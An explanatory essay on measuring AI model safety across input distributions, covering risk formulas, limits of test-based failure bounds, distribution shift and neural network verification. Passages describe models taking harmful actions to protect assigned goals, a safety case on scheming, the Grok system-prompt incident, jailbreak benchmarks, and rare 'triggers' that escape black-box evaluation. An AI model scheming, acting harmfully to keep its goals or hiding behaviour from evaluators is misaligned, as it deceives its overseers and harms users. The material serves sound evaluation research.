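# Can a model's safety be assessed without knowing what inputs it will meet?

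## What does it mean to call a model safe, and where do its inputs come in?

A modern AI model is a large mathematical function that turns inputs, such as text or images, into responses. Developers choose its structure, and training sets the numbers inside it. Before release, developers try to find out how likely the model is to cause harm, mostly by scoring its responses to test inputs. But the responses depend on the inputs as well as the model, and nobody has a full list of the inputs a model will receive in use. The same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, so it is not obvious what someone can conclude about its safety from the model alone.

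### Weights and inputs

Researchers call the numbers inside a model its weights, or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected nodes that process data, where each weight is the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The weights then stay fixed until the developer updates the model. The report also distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. Deployment means making a system available for real use.

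A language model's input for each response includes much more than the question a user types. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists system instructions, tools, external data and the message history. The system instructions, or system prompt, come from whoever built the product. An agent, meaning a model that uses tools in a loop, also adds to its own input as it works. When it opens a file or a web page, the contents become part of its next input. By the fortieth step of a coding task, the input includes the results of thirty-nine earlier steps, which did not exist when the task began. Small details in this material can matter, and Anthropic gives the example of a file named test_utils.py, which implies one purpose in a folder of tests and another in a folder of core code.

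Changing one part of the input can drastically change a product's behaviour. On July 7, 2025, an update at Elon Musk's company xAI restored a set of old instructions to its chatbot Grok and stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed the system prompt and not the underlying model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reported. If that is right, the weights stayed the same throughout. They may still have contributed, since another model might have ignored the same instructions, and Musk's own explanation at the time was that the bot was "too compliant to user prompts".

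### Risk, and three things "safe" can mean

An input distribution assigns to every possible input the share of use that it makes up. The deployment distribution covers real use, and the test distribution covers the tests before release. Nobody can write either one out in full, but the idea is exact, and it allows an exact definition of risk. Let θ stand for the weights, f_θ(x) for the model's response to an input x, L for the loss (a number for how much harm that response does) and D for the distribution. Then

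R(θ, D) = E_{x∼D} [ L(f_θ(x)) ]

or in words, the risk is the expected loss when inputs come from D. (Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the expectation runs over that randomness too.) If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else, R is the probability that the next input produces a failure.

Suppose a model fails on 1 in 10 inputs of some type T and on 1 in a million of all others. T could be questions about drug doses, say, or tasks in which the model can send email. In one product T makes up 0.001% of inputs, and in another it makes up 5%:

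0.00001 × 0.1 + 0.99999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.000002

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.005

That is about 2 failures in a million inputs for the first product and about 5 in 1,000 for the second. Both products use the same weights, but the risk differs about 2,500-fold. At a million inputs a day, the first product fails about twice and the second about 5,000 times. The weights determine which inputs lead to failure, but the failure rate also depends on how often those inputs appear in each product's input distribution.

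Calling this model safe could be a claim about its average behavior on one distribution D, that R(θ, D) is at most some number ε. An example is "Fewer than 3 failures in a million on last month's traffic." This is true of the first product, but it gives the operator of the second no information.

A more ambitious approach is to bound the risk over a family of distributions, so that R(θ, D) is at most ε for every D in a stated family. If the developer knows only that T will never exceed 5% of inputs, the risk is at most about 5 in 1,000. Without that cap, the bound rises to 1 in 10. But the 1 in 10 is an average over inputs of type T, and a user who finds the inputs that fail and sends only those gets a failure every time. If the family has to allow for such a user, no bound below 1 holds.

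A guarantee states that the loss stays at or below ε for every input x in a stated set. This is a claim about the worst case, meaning the model's most harmful behaviour on any input in the set, however rare. A single failing input breaks the guarantee, even if no user ever types it. A guarantee holds under every distribution that stays inside the set, so it appeals to people who don't know D. It requires a proof, which researchers can produce for some models and some sets, and someone must then keep the inputs inside the set.

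Engineers in other fields routinely state the conditions under which something is safe. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* gives the example of a metal rod, which might be rated for a certain load, for a certain time, within a certain temperature range. Machine learning models have no such rating, and the essay concludes that checking their safety without a standard is meaningless. That seems too strong. As one commenter replied, the same rod in the same car is exactly as safe whether or not anyone has written the standard. Likewise, R(θ, D) has a value even when nobody knows D. But without stated conditions, people can't say what that value is, and they may well go on calling the model safe anyway, which was the essay's complaint.

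### The case against safety as a property of the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask a safety question about a model without first specifying a context of use.

Narayanan and Kapoor's leading example is phishing. A phishing email might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and that they need to open an attachment. The text reads like an ordinary work email. The malicious part is the attachment, or the web page behind a link, and the model that writes the email never receives either. To make a model refuse to write phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails at all, which would also stop marketers from using it for theirs. Disinformation is similar, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of true news stories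 and add the misleading framing afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

The slogan in their title covers two claims. The first is that risk varies with the mix of inputs, as in the type-T example. *AI as Normal Technology*, a later essay by the same pair for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a real case. A sepsis prediction tool from the medical software company Epic seemed highly accurate when validated internally but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. It based its predictions partly on whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics. Knowing more about D helps with this kind of problem, because a developer who knew the conditions of use could test under them.

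The other claim is that some harm depends on facts that no input reveals, so for that harm even complete knowledge of the inputs would not be enough. Suppose a fraction q of the people who send a certain email request are phishers and the rest are honest. Helping a phisher does harm H, and refusing an honest sender does harm B. A model that always helps has an expected loss of qH, one that always refuses has an expected loss of (1 − q)B, and one that helps at random falls in between. The lowest achievable loss is the smaller of those two numbers, which is still above zero. Retraining can't reduce it, because both kinds of sender typed the same words. More information can reduce it, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor expect more from analysts who review an account with hundreds of queries than from a model that has to judge one query at a time.

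The size of the harm also depends on the surroundings. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants agreed on this, whatever else they meant by safety: a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than the same robot spilling it in the home of a person who needs assistance. Safety engineers have long held a similar view. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) applies to AI the engineer Nancy Leveson's view that safety emerges from a whole system and never belongs to a single component.

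Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias or adversarial inputs. They also allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They originally listed non-consensual intimate imagery as well, but removed it after a reader pointed out that a model doesn't have the information to determine whether the person pictured consented, which is the same problem as with phishing.

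### What the model alone can still reveal

Seven weeks later, Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety interventions make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its context, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is surely right, but it concerns where to intervene. A developer can sensibly intervene on a model without being able to measure safety at the model level.

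The better case for measurement starts from capability. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. A propensity is a tendency to do something. Inability is a worst-case property, so it holds under every D. If a model cannot find a working attack on a bank's servers, however cleverly anyone asks, no mix of inputs will make it produce one. To look for inability, evaluators can test a version of the model that refuses nothing, so that refusals don't hide what it is able to do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls this version the pre-mitigation model.

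Nobody can yet test for inability with much confidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. A claim of inability also needs to state its conditions. Google DeepMind published an argument that one of its models was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims against its developers. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the reviewers report that they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its long-term memory, its tools and the software around it. The difference matters because a model that fails at a task unaided may manage it with a search engine and somewhere to keep notes.

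Propensities are harder to attribute to the weights, though some evidence suggests they are partly stable. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in scenarios where a goal conflicted with avoiding harm. The importance of the goal and the severity of the harm explained over half of the variation in held-out cases, which looks like a real disposition. But the rate of harmful choices fell when the scenario was fictional or the model had to retrieve the facts itself, and it rose when the model had to act through a tool call. An evaluator who tried only fictional scenarios would have underestimated the rate. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also points out that outputs under sampled conditions don't uniquely identify the dispositions behind them. Two models can therefore match on every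 test and still behave differently on an input that nobody tried.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

If a measurement always comes from a particular set-up, one remedy is to limit the claim to that set-up, as Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the weights, S the scaffolding (the prompt, memory, retrieval, interface and tools) and C the context (the users, the task and the oversight). In their hypothetical example, two clinical assistants have identical weights, but one answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the other has instructions to ask about history, medications and allergies first. No test of the weights alone could distinguish the two products. Much of S and some of C reach the model as input,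 so to that extent the argument restates that R depends on D. The rest of C, such as who checks the answer before a patient acts on it, belongs with the phishing problem.

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort evidence into four levels: the model as trained, its responses to fixed inputs, its conduct over a whole interaction, and the deployed system. They audited eleven benchmarks to see which level current tests reach. Two outside coders scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight dimensions of interaction. None scored above zero for verification support, meaning whether the model's output helps a user check it, and neither did five further benchmarks. WildBench draws its tasks from over a million real conversations with chatbots, yet it scores only the final response. Realistic inputs don't help much if the loss leaves out what matters in use. The audit covers what benchmarks score, not how models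 perform. Its dimensions come from research on human–computer interaction, and the researchers accept that a different rubric would produce a different audit.

Their second study held the weights fixed and varied the system prompt. Three models each answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four prompts, which makes 180 transcripts. One prompt was plain, one required clarifying questions first, one required a plan for the user to confirm, and one required a confidence level, the assumptions made and ways to check the answer. Coders who did not know which prompt lay behind a transcript scored it from 0 to 2. These are the mean scores for verification support on the questions that left out needed details, with 12 transcripts behind each figure:

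| Model | Plain | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Support checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The same prompt raised Claude's score to the maximum and had no measurable effect on GPT-4o's. The differences for Llama were not statistically significant. The study is small, and the last prompt asks for almost exactly what the coders scored, so Claude's 2.00 may show little more than that it followed instructions. The coders could probably also guess which prompt had produced an answer that ended in a list of assumptions. None of the scores measures harm. GPT-4o's results are slight evidence against the thesis, because on this one measure a test under any of the four prompts would have predicted the other three, although nobody could have known that without varying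 the prompt.

From this, Vishwarupe and colleagues derive a rule that evidence from one level is enough for a claim at that level, but gives "only an upper bound" for claims at higher levels. The first half holds, but the second can't be right as a statement about scores, since Claude did far better with the right scaffold than with the plain prompt. The researchers want developers to report how model M scored, on which dimensions, under scaffold S and in context C, instead of saying "model M is aligned". A developer knows M before release and S for its own products, but has to guess C or rely on records of past use.

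## What do test results say about inputs drawn from somewhere else?

A developer who tests a model on a few thousand prompts and finds no failures still has to estimate how often it will fail on the millions of inputs users will send. This is easiest when the test prompts come from the same distribution as users' inputs, but even then it takes a great many tests to establish that the failure rate is low.

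### When the tests match real use

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes all n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3, and it is lower when p is higher. Statisticians therefore take 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no failures, though the true rate may be far lower, or zero. The bound is 1% after 300 clean tests and 1 in a million after 3 million.

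Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses all of them has an upper bound of 0.57%, or 1 in 174. Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given failure rate would get through a test without a single failure:

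| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A test run with no failures can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on which failure rates are being compared. If a model passes all 520 prompts, the odds that its failure rate is 1 in 200 rather than 1 in 100 rise by a factor of about 14. The odds that it is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000 rise by a factor of only 1.3.

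All of this assumes that the tests are independent, but benchmark prompts often aren't, because their writers tend to produce many versions of one template. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With k = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

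Test results also depend on what the developer counts. Anthropic reported that four of 328 harmful prompts led its model Claude 2 to give a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and counted prompts rather than responses. As Kaur points out, nobody can calculate the failure rate per response from these figures, and that is the rate users experience.

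### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight-control system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. Even 10,000 copies running in parallel would take an average of about 114 years to produce one failure.

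The method still fails if engineers fix bugs as they appear. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to a real program's failure record and projected that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Their argument allows an exception for a system that receives inputs slowly and that engineers can test quickly. If a program received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take only 1.32 years. Language models partly fit this exception because a developer can test thousands of copies at once. The flight controller handles ten inputs a second, so it needs a failure rate below about 3 in 10^15 per input. Few people would require a chatbot to be that reliable. Still, 3 million tests without a failure do not rule out one failure a day in a product that receives a million inputs a day.

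Someone must also judge whether each response is a failure. If the judge misses half the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reviewed two decades of this debate and found that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts had shifted to whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method for recognising failures. They also corrected readers who credited them with a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on how much testing is feasible.

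*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli by considering what an observer should believe. For an observer with no prior opinion of a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), or one half when t equals t₀. By the same reasoning, a million tests without a failure justify roughly even odds that the next million inputs will cause no failure either. An observer who began with strong confidence could conclude more, but that conclusion would rest mostly on the starting belief, which would need its own justification.

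Littlewood and Strigini added that test cases have to be statistically representative of real use, and that they knew of no way to carry a reliability figure from one environment to another. Mechanical engineers often can, because a test under heavy stress also covers lighter use. A rod that holds two tonnes will hold one. Software has no such scale of stress, because its failures come from particular combinations of events. Testing a model with jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get past its refusals, doesn't cover ordinary use in the way a heavy load covers a lighter one. The model could refuse every jailbreak and still give the wrong drug dose in answer to a polite question.

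### Capping the change in the mix

Kaur notes that without some assumption linking tests to deployment, a test run with no failures places no upper bound on deployment risk. All the model's failures could occur on inputs that almost never appear in the tests but make up nearly everything users send.

That is an extreme case, but test prompts do differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another attack benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows only that attack benchmarks don't resemble ordinary traffic, and their designers never intended them to. The benchmarks may resemble real attacks quite well, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

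Even a change in how a prompt asks for an answer can invalidate a test result. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used a model that answers only when its confidence passes a threshold meant to keep the risk of error at or below 10%. The risk was 7.8% with a formal academic prompt, but 20.3% with a prompt that asked for explicit reasoning steps. Resetting the threshold on examples of the new prompt lowered the risk to 6.7%, but the researchers had to know which prompt was coming.

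The simplest link between tests and deployment is a cap on how much more often any input can appear in use. Let P_test(x) and P_dep(x) be the probabilities of input x in tests and in deployment, and let ℓ(x) be the model's expected loss on x. Suppose that no input is more than Γ times as likely in deployment as in tests. Then

R_dep = Σ P_dep(x) ℓ(x) ≤ Σ Γ P_test(x) ℓ(x) = Γ × R_test

so the deployment risk is at most Γ times the test risk. Three million clean tests bound the test risk at 1 in a million. If Γ is 100, they bound the deployment risk at 1 in 10,000, and a developer who wanted 1 in a million in deployment would need 300 million clean tests.

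This bound covers a whole family of distributions. It requires a correct value of Γ, which the test results can't provide, but no deployment records. In the earlier example of two products with the same weights, type T makes up 0.001% of inputs in the first and 5% in the second, so Γ is 5,000. If the first product's traffic serves as the test distribution, the test risk is 2 in a million and the bound for the second product is 1 in 100. The true risk there is 1 in 200. The bound is twice the true risk because it multiplies every failure by 5,000, although half the failures in the first product occur on inputs that aren't type T.

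That calculation assumed that the mix of inputs within T stays the same. Strictly, the cap has to hold for every input, and long conversations almost never repeat word for word, so nobody can check it by counting. Developers can compare the shares of broad types of input, but this can miss changes within a type. If one user posts a working jailbreak online, a particular role-play request might go from almost never appearing to appearing thousands of times a day, while role-play requests overall make up the same share of traffic as before.

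The bound fails completely if some deployment inputs never occur in tests, because then no finite Γ exists. If such inputs make up a share u of deployment, and the loss never exceeds 1, the most anyone can say is

R_dep ≤ Γ × R_test + u

where Γ now applies only to the other inputs. Suppose the developer adds a tool after testing, and 1% of inputs now contain its output. No number of clean results from the old tests can bring the bound below 1%. A benchmark has an even more basic version of this problem. As a fixed list of 520 prompts, it gives every other prompt a probability of zero, so anyone who wants to apply the bound must first treat the list as a sample from something wider.

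### Using a sample of real inputs

Developers often have some inputs from deployment without having judged the model's responses to them. These inputs can replace the single cap Γ with a separate weight for each input, w(x) = P_dep(x)/P_test(x). Multiplying each test loss by its weight and taking the average gives an estimate of deployment risk, since

R_dep = Σ P_test(x) w(x) ℓ(x)

Statisticians call this importance weighting. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) uses it to predict a language model's score on a new benchmark from its results on an old one. The method fits one statistical model to the old prompts and another to the new ones, then weights each old prompt by the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to it.

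The identity holds only if every deployment input can also occur in tests. In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) add the condition that the same input must have the same expected loss in testing and deployment. This is reasonable when the harm depends only on the input and the response. It fails for phishing, where a marketer and a criminal can send identical requests.

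Large weights make the estimate less reliable even when both conditions hold. Suppose a developer draws 3 million tests from the first product's traffic and wants to estimate the risk in the second. Only about 30 of the tests are of type T, and each gets a weight of 5,000, while the rest get about 0.95. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a standard measure of how much information remains after weighting, and here it is only about 12,000. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) connects this measure to the variance of the estimate, which grows when a few samples carry very large weights. The developer also has to estimate the weights, and *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) reports that the results of a popular method vary greatly from sample to sample when the weights have no upper limit.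 Clipping the largest weights steadies the estimate but gives too little weight to the inputs most underrepresented in the tests.

If all 3 million tests pass, the weighted average failure rate is zero for any weights, so the developer again needs an upper bound. Passing 30 tests of type T shows only that the failure rate on T is below about 10%. Because T makes up 5% of the second product's inputs, the deployment risk could be as high as 1 in 200, which matches the Γ bound. The developer could use the same knowledge better by choosing more tests of type T. If 3,000 of them pass, the upper bound on T's contribution falls to 5 in 100,000.

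Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that adds a penalty for the change in distribution instead of multiplying by it. Their theory concerns classifiers, such as a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then has to serve a new user. Leaving out an allowance for sampling error, the bound is

deployment error ≤ test error + ½d + λ

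The term d measures the distance between the two input distributions, counting only differences that could matter to classifiers of a stated class. To estimate it, a researcher mixes inputs from both sources and trains a classifier to tell which source each came from. The more accurate this classifier is, the larger d is. The estimate requires inputs from deployment but no labels (the correct answers). The term λ is the combined error, over both sources, of the best single classifier in the class. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well on both sources. Measuring λ would require labels from deployment, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it the "nonestimable term".

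When failures are rare, the added penalty can be much larger than the risk itself. T's share of inputs changes by 5 percentage points between the two products, so ½d can add up to 5 percentage points to a true risk of 0.5%. The allowance for sampling error is a bigger problem, because it grows with the complexity of the class and, for networks with billions of weights, would exceed 1 at any realistic number of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues' result is a good account of what transfer from one setting to another depends on, but it can't produce a useful failure rate for a large language model.

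Distributionally robust methods calculate the worst expected loss over a set of plausible deployment distributions. The Γ bound is a simple case, in which the worst distribution puts as much weight as the cap allows on the inputs where the model fails. The developer has to know enough about deployment to decide how large to make the set.

Lin and colleagues give one way to choose it. They start from a weighted estimate, which needs unlabelled texts from deployment. This estimate can miss information, because a program that compares two sets of texts first turns them into lists of numbers, which loses some detail, and because facts such as who wrote a text may not be in the text at all. Their worst case is the weighted estimate plus ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν. Two of these terms can be calculated from the data: σ, which measures how poorly the recorded features predict the loss, and ν, which grows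 as the weights become more uneven. The other three describe how strongly the missing information affects the loss and the weights, so they can't be calculated this way. To help choose values for them, the researchers suggest hiding some known features and measuring how much difference that makes.

Researchers tested a standard estimate and a worst-case bound with GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and two altered versions of it. The standard estimate was too optimistic on both versions, and more so on the one that changed the logic of the problems. The worst-case bound matched the true score once they assumed that missing information had a strong enough effect, but they used the true score to find that strength, which somebody would have to guess in deployment. When they used older language models such as BERT to compare MATH with the harder version, the two sets appeared to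 overlap almost completely. A developer comparing tests with real traffic could likewise conclude that they match because the tool can't detect the difference.

### Triggers that the tests miss

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves that in one situation more careful analysis can't get around some of these limits. In that situation, the model behaves badly on a kind of input, called a trigger, that is rare in tests but common in use. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car whose tests include hardly any snow and whose owner lives somewhere snowy. Let ε now stand for the trigger's probability in tests (not for a limit on risk), δ for its probability in deployment, and L for the extra expected loss it causes.

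The proof compares this model with a safe one that responds identically to every input except the triggers. In deployment, their risks differ by at least δL. An evaluator draws m independent inputs from the test distribution, and with probability (1 − ε)^m none of them is a trigger. The results are then the same for both models. If either model is equally likely, the evaluator's estimate will be on the wrong side of the midpoint at least half the time, and so wrong by at least δL/2. However the evaluator analyses the results, the expected error for at least one of the two models is therefore no smaller than

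(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

If a trigger appears in 1 test input in a million, an evaluator who runs 100,000 tests has about a 90% chance of never meeting it. If the trigger makes up 10% of deployment inputs and always causes a failure that the safe model avoids, the evaluator's expected error is at least 2.3 percentage points, although the trigger adds only 1 in a million to the risk under the test distribution. To meet the trigger with probability 1 − η, the evaluator needs about ln(1/η)/ε tests, where ε is the trigger's share of test inputs. A 95% chance requires about 3 million tests, which matches the rule of three. If only one trigger input in ten produced the bad response, the evaluator would need about 30 million tests to have the same chance of seeing it.

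This evaluator is passive, and keeps drawing from the same distribution whatever happens. A real tester can choose each input in the light of earlier responses. Srivastava proves a bound for this adaptive case as well, but it is much weaker:

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers and L = 1, it rules out only an expected error smaller than about 1 in 4 million. The formula no longer includes the deployment frequency δ because of how the proof chooses the triggers. It assigns every possible input a random number between 0 and 1, and makes an input a trigger if its number is below ε. Any question the tester chooses then has a chance ε of being a trigger, however cleverly it is chosen. Averaged over the random assignment, triggers also make up a share ε of the inputs users send, whatever the deployment distribution is. Triggers can be rare in testing but common in deployment only if something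 steers deployment inputs towards them. Srivastava achieves this in a separate theorem by giving the deployment side a cryptographic secret that the tester lacks.

According to the paper's abstract, no black-box evaluator (one who sees only responses) can reliably estimate deployment risk for such models when triggers are this rare in tests. The adaptive theorem alone doesn't support that claim. The passive bound applies to testers who don't know what to look for and keep sampling the same traffic. In the snow example, it no longer applies if a tester thinks of snow and tests in it.

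The theorems also assume that the model behaves on every other input as if it had no trigger, and that safe and unsafe responses to a trigger are always distinct. Srivastava constructs the worst models that fit these assumptions and accepts that typical trained models may not resemble them. An extension to less distinct responses seems to contain a mistake, since its adaptive bound falls to zero in the case where it should match the original bound. The main theorems don't rely on the extension.

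How much a tester gains by choosing inputs depends on the tester's skill, which Kaur proposes measuring. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. A fixed benchmark meant to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide the same evidence. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and testers would have to measure real ones by trying the campaign on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. According to Kaur, developers routinely build unsafe models for such purposes but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

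## Can a guarantee cover every input?

A test result depends on where the test inputs came from. Formal verification avoids this by proving something about a whole set of inputs at once. An engineer writes down a set X and a property ψ that the outputs should have, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds

where f is the network. Such a proof holds however often each input occurs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe how verifiers do this in practice. They look for a counterexample, meaning an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false. If a verifier finds one, anyone can check it by running the network once. If the verifier shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property.

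X and ψ both have to be exact, so much of what people want from a network can't be proved. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that should recognise dogs. Proving that it always does so would require a mathematical statement of which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could write that statement probably wouldn't need the network. Researchers therefore mostly verify properties that are easier to state, such as robustness, meaning that a small change to a picture doesn't change the label the network gives it.

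### A network with two units

Many verifiers are built for networks of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Here is a network with two inputs and two such units:

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

b = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

output = a + b

For any input, at most one of the units is above zero, so the output is the distance |x₁ − x₂|. Let X be the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let ψ be "the output is at most 1". This is easy to see from the formula, since two numbers between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, but a verifier has to work from the weights alone.

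The method that needs the least computation passes intervals through the network. On the unit square, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so a lies between 0 and 1. So does b, and their sum therefore lies between 0 and 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows a and b to both be 1, which would require x₁ to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

Splitting the square into two cases solves the problem. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then b is zero and the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ ≤ x₂, then a is zero and the output is x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The cases cover the whole square, so the true maximum is 1, which completes the verifier's proof.

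Better bounds sometimes make the split unnecessary. When a ReLU unit's weighted sum z lies between −1 and 1, its output never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using that line for both units gives

a + b ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out because the lines keep the information that a and b depend on the same two inputs, which intervals lose. A widely used method called CROWN carries linear bounds of this kind through every layer of a network.

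The proof holds for every distribution on the square, including that of an adversary who always picks the worst point, but it doesn't cover points outside. On a square with sides of length 2, the same weights produce an output of 2 for the input (2, 0), and the property is false. Relying on the proof therefore still requires knowing that the inputs will stay inside the smaller square.

Real networks are harder to read than this one. Bollig shows a three-unit network that outputs exactly the larger of its two inputs, and a second with the same structure but weights such as 0.33 and −1.03. The second network outputs 3.049 for 3 and 2, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. It seems to approximate the maximum, but it would take a verifier to establish how closely and over what range.

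### Collision avoidance for aircraft

An early success was *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which verified properties of a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft whether to turn to avoid another aircraft. The system's developers had trained 45 small networks, totaling less than 3 megabytes, to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible pieces of advice, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

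All five inputs are physical quantities with known limits, so an engineer can write X in one line. One property says that the network must not choose "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone, and both are flying at 960 feet per second or more. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks it applied to, in about eight hours of computing. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations could rule out bad advice for inputs between the ones tested.

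They proved another property, about distant, slow aircraft, for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. For one network, the verifier found an input on which the advice broke a consistency rule and disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already suggested this problem, and the plan was to retrain the network.

One property stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. It was false for 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues found the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so the mistake was in the property. If a badly chosen property had been proved instead, the result would have been just as misleading and the mistake much harder to notice. The proofs also do not establish that aircraft following the advice will avoid colliding, which the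 researchers left for future work.

### Why larger networks are harder

Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so 300 units have 2^300 possible combinations, or about 10^90, too many for any verifier to check one by one. Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, splits a unit into its two cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. On eight simple test questions about these networks, two general-purpose solvers found no answers within four hours, while Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds.

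Nobody knows a method that avoids exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, by showing that a ReLU network can encode a standard kind of logic puzzle. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause might be "A or B or C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − (A + B + C))

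which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. It then adds up the results for all n clauses. The total can reach n only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that could always decide this quickly could also quickly solve every such puzzle.

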